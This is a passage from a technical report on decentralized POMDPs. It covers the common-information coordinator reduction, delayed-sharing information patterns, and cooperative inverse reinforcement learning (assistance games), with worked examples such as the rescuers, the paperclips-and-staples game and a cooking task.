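$$V_t(b)=\max_{\gamma}\Big[\sum_x b(x)\,R(s,\gamma(x))+\sum_z\Pr(z\mid b,\gamma)\,V_{t+1}\big(F(b,\gamma,z)\big)\Big],\qquad V_{h+1}=0,$$

where $s$ is the world state in $x$. (Nayyar and colleagues minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward.) The value is again piecewise linear and convex, so existing POMDP algorithms can in principle solve the program, though each of the coordinator's "actions" is a whole set of functions.

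*Stage 4* proves that the coordinated system and the original team can achieve exactly the same expected payoffs. *Stage 5* carries the solution back to the team. There is an optimal joint policy in which every agent acts by a rule of the form

$$a_t^i=\hat g_t^i(o_t^i,m_t^i,b_t).$$

The shared record can grow without limit, but the agents need only the belief $b_t$ computed from it. To choose an action, each agent looks up the coordinator's best prescription for $b_t$ and applies its own part of that prescription to its private information.

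### Why the agents need no coordinator

The fourth stage must show that each system can simulate the other. This makes the theorem useful, because the agents in the original problem have no coordinator to send them prescriptions.

Suppose first that the agents use any joint strategy $g$. The coordinator can substitute the shared memory $c_t$ into each agent's strategy, which leaves a function of that agent's private information alone. This function is a prescription. With the starting state and all the noise fixed, the agents' first observations are the same in both systems, and so are their first actions. The next state and both kinds of memory then match too, and the argument repeats to the last step. Because this holds for every starting state and every realization of the noise, the two systems have the same expected payoff.

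Going the other way, suppose someone has found a good coordination strategy $d$ and given it to all the agents before play. At step 2 the coordinator would choose $\gamma_2=d_2(c_2,\gamma_1)$, so an agent that wants to know its own prescription must know $\gamma_1$, which nobody has sent it. But $\gamma_1=d_1(c_1)$, and $c_1$ is part of $c_2$. The agent can work it out:

$$\gamma_1=d_1(c_1),\qquad \gamma_2=d_2(c_2,\gamma_1),\qquad \gamma_3=d_3(c_3,\gamma_1,\gamma_2),\ \dots$$

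Each agent can redo this chain from the shared memory alone, so all the agents arrive at the same prescriptions, including those for their partners. An agent therefore knows exactly how a partner will turn its private information into an action, but cannot tell what the action will be without that information.

The chain depends on the shared memory never losing entries. Nayyar and colleagues point out that the belief update would also fail if old entries disappeared, because a POMDP assumes that the decision-maker remembers what it has seen.

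Garrido-Merchán calls this kind of correspondence an exact reduction because it preserves the value of every strategy and the set of solutions. The coordinator is only a conceptual aid. Nayyar and colleagues note in their 2014 chapter that every agent could solve the coordinator's problem for itself. If there are several optimal solutions, such as the rescuers' two plans that always use the same door, the agents must break ties in the same way.

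### An action means nothing without the rule behind it

The prescription $\gamma_t$ appears in the belief update because the coordinator may see an agent's action without seeing the private information behind it. This matters if the rescuers from the earlier example enter one after the other, with the same signal accuracy of 0.8 and the same penalty of 20 for splitting up. The second rescuer then sees which door the first one chooses, so the first rescuer's action becomes common information while her signal stays private.

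Suppose she enters on the left. If her prescription was to follow her signal, the coordinator strikes out every case in which she heard "right". That leaves a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 that the victim is on the left and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 that the victim is on the right. Dividing by their sum gives 0.8 for the left-hand door. Under other prescriptions, the same action leads to other beliefs:

| First rescuer's prescription | Belief that the victim is on the left after she enters there | Best expected reward from that point |
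|---|---|---|
| **Follow the signal** | 0.8 | 6 |
| **Always go left** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Do the opposite of the signal** | 0.2 | −6 |

In all three rows the second rescuer should also go left, because splitting up would reduce the payoff too much. At the first step, the coordinator compares the values of the prescriptions and tells the first rescuer to follow her signal. By symmetry, this is worth 6 whichever door she enters. When neither rescuer could see the other, the pair could get at most 0. A planner who saw both signals would also get 6, so seeing one action is worth as much here as sharing both signals.

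An agent can also reveal information by not acting. The 2014 chapter by Nayyar and colleagues includes an application to a mobile phone network. A phone moves between cells and can register its location at a cost. When a call comes in, the network searches the cells one by one until it finds the phone. Because the network has no private information, the coordinator gives it a search order, but it gives the phone a rule that says in which cells to register.

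Suppose the phone is equally likely to be in any of four cells and has not moved since it last had a chance to register. If its rule was never to register, its silence gives no information and the network searches 2.5 cells on average. If its rule was to register in the first two cells, silence means the phone is in one of the other two, and the average falls to 1.5.

In an ordinary POMDP, which has one decision-maker, the belief that follows from a given history of actions and observations is the same whatever strategy produced those actions. *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing* (Mahajan, 2014) contrasts this with the case of several decision-makers, where the belief based on common information depends on the agents' strategies. The coordinator avoids this problem by treating prescriptions as its actions. It always knows which prescriptions it has issued,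 and given those, the belief no longer depends on the coordination strategy that selected them, so dynamic programming works as usual.

### Why improving one agent at a time is not enough

Before this theorem, researchers often used the *person-by-person approach*, which studies best responses one agent at a time. If an agent's best response had some property whatever the others did, then at least one optimal joint strategy had it too. Repeating this argument for each agent could show that all of them can safely ignore certain information.

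The theorem is that agents can ignore everything in the shared record except the common-information belief. The person-by-person approach cannot prove this, because an agent's best response to an arbitrary partner may depend on other parts of the record. Suppose the record starts with a coin toss unrelated to the victim, and one rescuer always goes left after heads and right after tails. With a penalty of −20, the other rescuer should follow the coin too, so she must remember the toss even though it has no effect on the belief about the victim or the signals. The rescuers would lose nothing if both ignored the coin, but neither can safely ignore it while the other follows it.

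The person-by-person approach can still remove private information before the coordinator starts. Mahajan gives the example of two users transmitting over one channel. Each can store one packet, and a transmission succeeds only if the other user stays silent. Both see all past transmissions. Given that record, what each user has stored is independent of what the other has stored, under any strategies. A user can therefore forget what it stored at earlier steps and needs only to know whether it has a packet now, whatever its partner does.

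After this simplification, the coordinator chooses among only four pairs of prescriptions. A user without a packet cannot transmit, so each user's prescription only specifies whether to transmit if it has one. If each user has a packet with probability $q$, letting only one of them transmit succeeds with probability $q$, and letting both transmit succeeds with probability $2q(1-q)$. For a single step, the coordinator should therefore let both transmit when $q < 1/2$ and only one otherwise. Over several steps, it must also consider what it will learn. For example, if both were told to transmit and a collision follows, it learns that both have packets.

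The older designer's approach also finds the best joint strategy, but it plans without observations. At each step, the designer chooses complete strategies that map private and shared information to actions, covering every shared record that might arise. The coordinator chooses only the part that applies to the record it has seen. In the static example, the designer compares 256 pairs, while the coordinator compares 16 for each shared record. The coordinator also has less to track. For example, if all agents make the same observations and nothing is private, its state is a belief about the world given those observations, whereas the designer must track a joint distribution over the world state and every possible sequence of observations.

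### Delayed sharing: a conjecture and its correction

The delayed-sharing model was the standard test of ideas about common information for forty years. Witsenhausen proposed it in 1971, in a paper on separating estimation from control. The shared record in this model grows at every step, and he conjectured a form for the optimal strategies that would let agents condense the record.

Several papers in the mid-1970s relied on versions of the conjecture for a one-step delay. In 1978, Varaiya and Walrand showed that it is correct in that case and constructed a counterexample with a two-step delay. The right form for longer delays remained open until 2011, when Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis found it with the coordinator method. In that form, each agent uses its own recent data together with the common-information belief about the current state and all agents' recent data.

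The later theorem helps to explain why two steps differ from one. Nayyar and colleagues show that the coordinator can leave the agents' current observations out of its belief. The chance of each observation in a given world state is part of the model, so the coordinator can always put them back:

$$b_t(s,o,m)=b_t(s,m)\,\Pr(o\mid s)$$

With a one-step delay, each agent's only private information is its current observation. The local memories are empty, so the coordinator's belief reduces to a belief about the world state given all past observations and actions, which is the same belief a single agent would have. Computing it doesn't require the past prescriptions, because every past action is shared along with the information it was based on.

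With a delay of two steps, each agent also knows its previous observation and action, which the others have not yet seen. The belief has to cover this private information, and the probability of each previous action depends on the prescription used at that step. The later result is simpler than the 2011 statistic, which also included the current observations.

A fixed sharing delay also limits the number of prescriptions. In the decentralized tiger problem without sharing, each agent's number of possible prescriptions grows with every sound it hears. With a delay of $k$ steps, only the latest $k$ sounds are private, so the number stops growing after $k$ sounds.

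### From nothing shared to everything shared

At one extreme, the agents share no information and the coordinator observes nothing. Its belief is then an unconditional distribution that depends only on the prescriptions so far, and its problem is the same as the designer's. The theorem still provides a dynamic program, but its statement about the form of optimal strategies adds nothing, because the distribution is known in advance and a rule that uses it alongside private information is still a function of private information alone.

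For problems with no last step, Nayyar and colleagues prove that there is an optimal rule $\hat g^i(o^i,m^i,b)$ that is the same at every step, provided that later rewards are discounted and the model does not change over time. But when the agents share no information, $b$ still changes from step to step in a predetermined way, so under this fixed rule an agent may need to respond differently to the same private information at different times.

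At the other extreme, all agents receive every observation as soon as it arrives. No agent has private information, so a prescription is just an action. The common-information belief is over the world state alone, and the dynamic program is that of an ordinary POMDP in which one decision-maker chooses every agent's action.

The decentralized tiger problem with three steps shows how much sharing can change both the value and the search. In each of the following cases, the best plan starts with two rounds of listening, which cost 4 in total:

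| When sounds become common | Private at the last step | Choices for the pair at the last step | Best expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Never** | Both of the agent's sounds | 6,561 | 5.19 |
| **One step late** | The agent's latest sound | 81 for each public record | 8.82 |
| **At once** | Nothing | 9 for each public record | 13.02 |

If the sounds become common one step late, both agents know the two sounds from the first round when they make their last choice. If those sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745, both agents open the door opposite them, whatever they have just heard in private. If the sounds disagree, both listen. The expected reward for the last step is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.815. If all four sounds are common, the agents open the door opposite the majority of the sounds and listen only after a tie, which raises the expected reward to about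 17.02. In this problem, a two-step delay would be no better than no sharing, because the first sounds would arrive too late to use.

### A recent attempt to simplify delayed sharing

In *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, Charalambous and Stavrou object that the existing solutions, including the one from 2011, lack two properties of ordinary POMDPs. In an ordinary POMDP, the dynamic program optimizes over actions instead of functions, and the belief depends on the actions taken but not on the strategy that led to them. They claim to restore both properties with a change of measure.

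The technique first treats all observations as noise, unrelated to the world or to each other, and then corrects for this with weights. Under this assumption, a rescuer's signal would point to the correct door half the time. Signals are actually correct with probability 0.8, so a correct one gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a wrong one gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After two "left" signals, the weighted value is 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28 for the left-hand door and 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08 for the right-hand door. These values don't add up to one, but their ratio gives the left-hand door a probability of 0.94, the same as Bayes' rule. Updating the values without dividing by their sum at each step keeps the update linear and easier to handle.

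Charalambous and Stavrou give each agent a weighted distribution over the world state and the other agents' private information, which the agent updates from the shared data and its own private data. They prove that this distribution doesn't depend on the agent's own strategy. In their dynamic program, the agent chooses a single action at each point.

It does, however, depend on the other agents' strategies, which the equations take as already fixed at their optimal values. Fixing them avoids the optimization over functions that Mahajan and Mannan argued is unavoidable for a program that finds all the agents' best policies at once. The paper's conditions are necessary and sufficient for person-by-person optimality, so the two agents in the earlier payoff table would satisfy them by both playing A, even though they would receive 0 when they could receive 10. The simplification therefore applies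 to checking whether any agent could do better by changing its strategy alone, while the coordinator's larger program finds the best joint strategy. The resulting strategies also use the whole shared history, which the common-information belief was meant to replace. The paper omits the proof of its first dynamic-programming theorem for lack of space.

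## Assistance games as an instance of the theorem

In the tiger and delayed-sharing problems, every agent keeps receiving private observations. The coordinator's problem is much smaller when only one agent has private information and that information never changes, as in assistance games. In these games, a human knows what she wants, a robot does not, and both receive the reward that her wants define. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games, which are usually called CIRL after its title.

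Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, assuming that she acts optimally for her own purposes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with using it to build helpful robots. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own might try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to the person. The assumption also rules out teaching, because the quickest way to make coffee is a poor way to show someone how. In their game, the robot's objective from the start is to maximize the human's reward, which it has to learn.

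### The game and who sees what

An assistance game is a tuple

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\lambda\rangle$$

with these elements:

- $S$, the set of world states;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions of the human and the robot;
- $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$, the probability that the two actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible reward parameters;
- $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the reward that both players receive if the parameter is $\theta$;
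- $P_0(s_0,\theta)$, the joint distribution of the starting state and the parameter;
- $\lambda$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Here $\theta$ is the reward parameter, although it stood for a history in the discussion of occupancy states. In the paper, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, but in this report it already denotes a prescription.

The game starts with a random draw of the initial state and $\theta$. At each step, both players see the world state, choose their actions simultaneously, and then see each other's actions. The next state follows from $T$. The players try to maximize the expected sum of $\lambda^t R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)$ over all steps $t$.

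| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| **The model, including the odds $P_0$** | Knows it | Knows it |
| **Current and past world states** | Sees them | Sees them |
| **Past actions of both players** | Sees them | Sees them |
| **The reward parameter $\theta$** | Sees it at the start | Never sees it |

The robot receives the reward but does not observe it. By the paper's definition, a robot policy can depend only on states and actions. If the robot could observe rewards, a single one might reveal $\theta$.

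In the paper's published NIPS reviews (2016), one reviewer thought it strange for the human to have a probability distribution over her own preferences and suggested reading $P_0$ as the robot's prior belief. The mathematics is the same either way, provided that the human knows this prior.

### What the coordinator chooses

Each part of the general theorem has a counterpart here:

| Common-information theorem | Assistance game |
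|---|---|
| **Common information** | All world states so far and all past actions |
| **Private information** | $\theta$ for the human, nothing for the robot |
| **Hidden state** | The pair $(s,\theta)$ |
| **Prescriptions** | A rule $\gamma^H:\Theta\to A^H$ for the human, an action $a^R$ for the robot |
| **Coordinator's next observation** | The human's action and the next world state |
| **Common-information belief** | The visible state $s$ and the robot's belief $b$ about $\theta$ |

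Both players see the current world state before they act, so we use the version of the theorem in which all agents can receive an observation at the same moment. The human must remember $\theta$, but because it never changes, we can model her as observing it again at every step, which leaves her local memory empty.

The robot gets an action instead of a rule because it has no private information. The coordinator sees everything the robot sees and nothing else, so its belief about $\theta$ is the robot's belief. The human needs a complete rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".

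### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper states that every assistance game has a corresponding POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy in the POMDP achieves the same expected total reward. The proof is a short version of the proof of the general theorem.

The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, which can take $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ values. When the coordinator chooses $(\gamma^H,a^R)$, the human's action is $\gamma^H(\theta)$, the reward is $R(s,\gamma^H(\theta),a^R;\theta)$, and the next world state has distribution $T(\cdot\mid s,\gamma^H(\theta),a^R)$. The parameter $\theta$ stays the same. The coordinator sees the human's action and the new world state. The reward and the distribution of the next hidden state and observation depend only on the current hidden state and the coordinator's current choice, so the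 coordinator faces a POMDP.

Now take any policies $\pi^H(h,\theta)$ and $\pi^R(h)$, where $h$ is the common history up to and including the current world state. After history $h$, the coordinator can choose

$$\gamma^H(\cdot)=\pi^H(h,\cdot),\qquad a^R=\pi^R(h).$$

For every value of $\theta$, this produces the same two actions as the players' own policies, so the expected totals are equal.

Like the general proof, the paper's proof also covers the other direction. Both players know $h$, so each can compute the coordinator's whole choice. The robot then takes $a^R$, and the human applies $\gamma^H$ to her own $\theta$.

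Another of the NIPS reviewers called this proof "either wrong or not clear enough". According to the supplement, the robot can simulate the coordinator, but the reviewer objected that the coordinator's choices include a rule for the human. The robot only has to work out that rule, which it can do without knowing $\theta$, and it needs the rule to interpret her actions. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a clearer version that treats each player's simulation separately.

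### Corollary 1: what each player has to keep track of

When the human takes action $a^H$ under the rule $\gamma^H$, the robot's new belief is

$$b'(\theta)=\frac{\mathbf 1[\gamma^H(\theta)=a^H]\;b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mathbf 1[\gamma^H(\theta')=a^H]\;b(\theta')}.$$

The transition probability $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ cancels because it is the same for every $\theta$ once both actions are known. The robot therefore learns about $\theta$ only from the human's actions. It rules out the values under which she would have acted differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

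In any POMDP, the best choice depends only on the current belief. The coordinator can see $s$, so its belief amounts to $s$ and $b$, and there is an optimal coordination strategy that picks $(\gamma^H,a^R)$ from those two alone. Written out for the two players, this is Corollary 1. There is an optimal pair of the form

$$a^R=\pi^R(s,b),\qquad a^H=\pi^H(s,b,\theta).$$

The robot can forget how it arrived at its belief. The human needs her own parameter, the world state and the robot's belief, but no other record of what has happened. (If the game has a fixed last step, the world state must include the step number.)

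### Why the hidden state does not grow

In a general team, the coordinator's hidden state includes all agents' private information, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially over time, as *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. In an assistance game, the human's only private information is $\theta$, learned before the first step, and the robot has none. Everything else becomes common information immediately, so the hidden part remains a single value of $\theta$ however long the common history grows.

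Small changes to the game would remove this advantage. If the robot also had a private sensor that gave one of two readings at each step, it could hold any of 1,024 records after ten steps. The coordinator would have to include these records in the hidden state and give the robot a rule that covered them all. A human who was still learning what she liked would also keep adding to her private information.

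If the human follows deterministic rules, each of her actions either rules out some parameters or changes nothing, so the robot's belief is always the original prior restricted to the parameters not yet ruled out. With $k$ possible parameters, there are at most $2^k-1$ such beliefs, however long the game lasts. With two parameters, the three beliefs are the prior, certainty about the first parameter, and certainty about the second. The coordinator can solve the game by working backwards over these beliefs and the world states, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters but not in the number of steps.

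### How many choices the coordinator has

The cost appears in the number of actions. The human's rule must specify one of $|A^H|$ actions for each of the $|\Theta|$ parameters, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. The robot's own action multiplies this by $|A^R|$, which gives

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|A^R|$$

coordinator actions at every step.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) includes a cooking task that shows how quickly the number rises. A human and a robot prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. At each step, each player prepares one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing. The reward is 1 if they make the meal the human wants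 and 0 otherwise.

If the world state records zero, one or two units of each ingredient, there are 27 world states. Each player has four actions. The counts for more recipes, with the same ingredients and actions, are:

| Possible recipes | Hidden states | Rules for the human | Coordinator actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 54 | 16 | 64 |
| **3** | 81 | 64 | 256 |
| **6** | 162 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
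| **10** | 270 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

Each extra recipe adds 27 hidden states but multiplies the number of coordinator actions by four. If the robot also knew the recipe, the game would be an ordinary MDP with 16 joint actions. Garrido-Merchán lists such shared-information teams as solvable in time polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging" because POMDPs are hard to solve and this one has so many actions. Malik and colleagues later found a way to avoid listing the human's rules.

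### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper includes a game small enough to solve by hand, in which a human and a robot make office supplies. The parameter $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples. A total of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth

$$\theta p+(1-\theta)q.$$

All values of $\theta$ are equally likely. The human moves first and makes two staples, a staple and a paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot sees which items she made but not their value. If it saw that two staples were worth 1.02, it could work out that $\theta$ is 0.49. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends. Rewards are not discounted.

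The dynamic program works backward from the last move, which is the robot's. The robot will learn nothing more, and the reward is linear in $\theta$, so only the mean $m$ of its belief matters. Its three options have expected rewards $90(1-m)$, $50$ and $90m$. Making 50 of each item is best when $m$ lies between 4/9 and 5/9. Otherwise, the robot should make 90 of the item that the human probably prefers.

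Suppose first that the human is *literal*, meaning that she acts as if she were alone and ignores what the robot will learn from her. Two staples are worth $2(1-\theta)$ to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth $2\theta$. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. If the robot sees two staples, its belief about $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. The total value is $92(1-\theta)$, or $92\theta$ in the paperclip case. The preferred item has an average weight of 0.75 in both cases, so the expected total is 92 × 0.75 = 69.00.

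This pair does badly when the human hardly cares which item she gets. At $\theta$ = 0.5, all three of her own options are worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot follows with 90 more, and the total is 46. If she had made one of each and the robot had followed with 50 of each, the total would have been 51.

Now let her take the robot's reply into account. If the robot always continues with whatever mix she started, her three options lead to totals of $92(1-\theta)$, 51 and $92\theta$. She should switch from two staples to one of each where the first two are equal:

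$$92(1-\theta)=51\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{41}{92}\approx0.446.$$

By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips at 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot's replies are still the best ones. The mean of its belief is about 0.22 after two staples, 0.5 after one of each and 0.78 after two paperclips.

To see how the expected total depends on the threshold, let the human make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$, and let the robot continue in kind. The total is then

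$$V(c)=2\int_0^c 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta+51(1-2c)=51+82c-92c^2,$$

which is largest at $c=41/92$, where it is about 69.27. The literal rule corresponds to $c=0.5$. The robot has 27 possible plans, one reply out of three for each of the human's three actions, and none of the other 26 allows a higher total.

| Human's rule | Robot's reply | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | Ignores her and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
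| **One of each for $\theta$ from 1/3 to 2/3** | Continues in kind | 68.11 |
| **Literal** | Continues in kind | 69.00 |
| **One of each for $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92** | Continues in kind | 69.27 |
| **Literal** | Already knows $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Most of the gain comes from the robot paying attention to the human, which adds 17.50 even when she makes no effort to teach. Her teaching adds only about 0.27 on average, changing the outcome in 11 per cent of cases and by at most 5. Little more could be gained, since even a robot that knew $\theta$ from the beginning would bring the total only to 69.28.

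### Where the teaching comes from

The reward includes no bonus for the human being understood or for the robot being certain. When $\theta$ is 0.49, the human makes one of each, although two staples would immediately be worth 0.02 more to her. The robot then makes goods worth 50 instead of 45.9, and she gains overall because she receives the robot's output too. A human who chooses actions partly to inform the robot is usually called *pedagogic*, and a robot that interprets her actions as chosen in that way is called *pragmatic*.

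By the same calculation, she sometimes does better not to teach. When $\theta$ is between 4/9 and 41/92, a robot that knew $\theta$ would make 50 of each. She still makes two staples, because making one of each would reduce the reward from her own items by slightly more than the robot's better reply would add. A human who follows the third-to-third rule in the table signals indifference too readily. She and her robot earn less than a literal human and her robot, because the robot too often makes 50 of each when 90 of one item would be better.

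The value of the robot's best move is $\max(90(1-m),\,50,\,90m)$, a convex function of the belief's mean $m$. As in the tiger problem, convexity implies that splitting one broad belief into several narrower ones never lowers the expected value. The human's rule determines how the belief splits. The coordinator chooses the rule that maximizes the value of the human's items plus the expected value of the robot's reply, so the best rule uses an informative action when doing so sacrifices little immediate value.

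One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the example works only because the human and the robot have different options. In this game it does. If both chose from 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips, a literal human would make 50 of each for exactly the values of $\theta$ at which the robot should. If both could make only two items, one of each would never beat the better of the other two options, so the robot would only need to know which item she preferred. In either version, the robot could do no better than copy her. Teaching becomes useful when the human's own best action would not convey information the robot will need. This can happen even when both have the same options, if the robot later faces a different situation.

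### Mutual best responses can still fall short

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office-supplies game to prove that literal behaviour need not be a best response to a robot that responds optimally to it. In their proof, the literal human makes one of each item only at exactly $\theta$ = 0.5, and the robot replies with 50 of each. Given this reply, the human also gains by making one of each for nearby values of $\theta$.

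This depends on the robot's reply to an action that it will almost never see. A literal human makes one of each with probability zero, so the robot loses nothing on average if it plans to respond to that action by making 90 staples. Given that plan, the human has no reason to make one of each, so her literal rule is still a best response. Neither player can improve on 69.00 alone, even though both would benefit from the extra 0.27. The shared reward makes teaching part of the joint optimum, but improving one player's policy at a time may not reach it.

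A worse pair of strategies is also stable. Suppose the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples and two staples when she wants paperclips, and the robot understands the reversed code. If $\theta$ is low, the total is $2\theta+90(1-\theta)$, so she loses a little value by making the wrong items herself. With the best thresholds for this code, 39/88 and 49/88, the pair earns about 68.28. Neither player can do better by changing alone, because a robot that read her paperclips as a request for paperclips would make 90 of the wrong item, and a human who started making the right items would mislead the robot.

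Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that assistance games can have such inferior pairs, using an example with lava. The human is equally likely to have either of two reward parameters, which differ only in whether lava is good or bad. She first demonstrates a route through an area without lava, where several routes are tied for best. The robot must later choose between an area with lava and one without. If she picks among the best routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and may as well choose at random too. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They would do better together if she took one of the best routes when lava was good and another when it was bad, and the robot chose its area accordingly. She would lose no reward by doing this, and swapping the meanings of the two routes would work just as well.

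## Removing the human's decision rules from the search

Malik and colleagues showed in 2018 that the coordinator in an assistance game doesn't have to list the human's possible rules, whose number grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters. If the coordinator first fixes the robot's current and future actions, it can find the human's best rule by looking at each parameter separately.

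### Conditional plans and alpha-vectors

A *conditional plan* describes an agent's whole future behaviour. It consists of an action to take now and another conditional plan for each observation that might follow. In the cooking task, the robot's plan might be to prepare meat now, then tomatoes if the human has just prepared tomatoes, and otherwise bread. We write the robot's plan as $\sigma=(a^R,v)$, where $a^R$ is its first action and $v(a^H,s')$ is the plan it follows after observing the human's action $a^H$ and the next world state $s'$.

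The *alpha-vector* of a plan lists the expected total reward from each hidden state if the robot follows that plan. In an assistance game it has one entry $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ for each pair of world state and reward parameter. The robot sees $s$ but not $\theta$, so the plan's value at belief $b$ is the weighted average $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$.

Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, builds plans backwards from the last step. At each step it combines every action with every way of assigning later plans to observations, and computes an alpha-vector for each resulting plan. It then *prunes* the plans that are not the best at any belief. When it reaches the first step, it picks the plan with the highest value at the starting belief. For the coordinator, an action is a pair $(\gamma^H,a^R)$, so every robot plan comes in a huge number of versions that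 differ only in the human's rule.

### The best rule, one parameter at a time

Suppose the cooking game lasts two steps and has a third recipe, a stew of one unit of meat and three of tomatoes. (A sandwich takes two of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes.) The robot follows the plan above. This table shows whether the pair can still finish the meal after each of the human's possible first actions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

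| Recipe she wants | Does nothing | Prepares bread | Prepares meat | Prepares tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sandwich** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Soup** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Stew** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The human has $4^3$ = 64 possible rules for her first action. The coordinator can find the best one by looking at 12 numbers and picking the largest in each row. She should start with tomatoes if she wants soup or stew, and with bread or nothing if she wants a sandwich. The plan succeeds for all three recipes, although the robot never learns whether she wants soup or stew. A robot that always prepared bread at the second step would fail with the stew, and one that always prepared tomatoes would fail with the sandwich.

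In general, let $Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)$ be the expected total if the human wants $\theta$, takes action $a^H$ now and acts optimally afterwards, while the robot follows $\sigma$. The value of giving her the rule $\gamma^H$ is

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\sigma\big(s,\theta,\gamma^H(\theta)\big).$$

Each term depends on the rule's action for only one parameter, so the coordinator can maximize the terms separately. With four actions and five parameters, the human has $4^5$ = 1,024 rules, but the coordinator needs only 5 × 4 = 20 values of $Q_\sigma$ to find the best one. It does not need the belief, because multiplying a term by $b(\theta)$ does not change which action maximizes it.

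The separation works only because the robot's plan is already fixed. In the coordinator's usual dynamic program, the robot's reply to an action depends on the human's whole rule, so changing what she does when she wants soup could change the value of what she does when she wants a sandwich. Under a fixed plan, the robot's reply to "tomatoes" is the same regardless of the rest of her rule.

### The update and its proof

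The modified Bellman update (a Bellman update computes values at one step from values at the next) puts this choice inside the alpha-vector:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a^H}\Big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\lambda\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta)\Big]$$

The bracket is $Q_\sigma(s,\theta,a^H)$. In the standard update there is no maximum, and the coordinator computes the bracket once for every rule it might give the human. (Malik and colleagues use a reward that depends only on the state and let the plan branch only on the human's action. In the cooking task this loses nothing, because the actions determine the next state.)

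Their Theorem 1 states that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for any assistance game. They prove this briefly by noting that the human knows $\theta$, so she can compute her action values from the alpha-vectors, and the maximum never discards her best action. The fuller argument works backwards from the last step, where $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ is the most that a human with parameter $\theta$ can get against $\sigma$. If this holds for all the later plans, then the bracket is the most she can get after taking $a^H$, and the maximum is the most she can get overall.

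If the robot's policy is deterministic, it amounts to some plan $\sigma$. Whatever the human does, she gets at most $\alpha_\sigma(s_0,\theta)$ for each $\theta$, so the expected total for the pair of policies is at most $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\alpha_\sigma(s_0,\theta)$. She can reach this bound by always choosing the maximizing action. Some deterministic pair is always optimal, so the best plan and her best response to it are jointly optimal.

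The coordinator considers all the robot's plans, or enough of them after pruning, and pairs each with the human's best response. Improving the two players' policies in turn, by contrast, can stop at a poor pair of mutual best responses. The argument also relies on the human having full information. If the robot had a private sensor, she could not tell from her own action and the world state which plan it would follow next, and would have to average over what it might have seen.

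### What remains expensive

The search no longer includes the human's rules, but it still includes the robot's plans. If there are $N$ plans for the remaining steps and the plan branches only on the human's action, adding a step gives

$$|A^R|\cdot N^{|A^H|}$$

plans before pruning. With four actions for each player, there are 4 plans for one step, 1,024 for two and about $4.4\times10^{12}$ for three. An extra recipe only adds entries to each alpha-vector, whereas an extra ingredient adds an action for both players and makes the number of plans rise much faster.

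Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, show that in general no efficient method can replace this search, even in a one-round game. In their game the human acts first and the robot replies. A robot policy is a list of replies, one for each human action, and they pair each list with the human's best response in the same way, parameter by parameter. They prove that finding a pair of policies guaranteed to earn more than a fraction $1-1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of the best possible reward is NP-hard.

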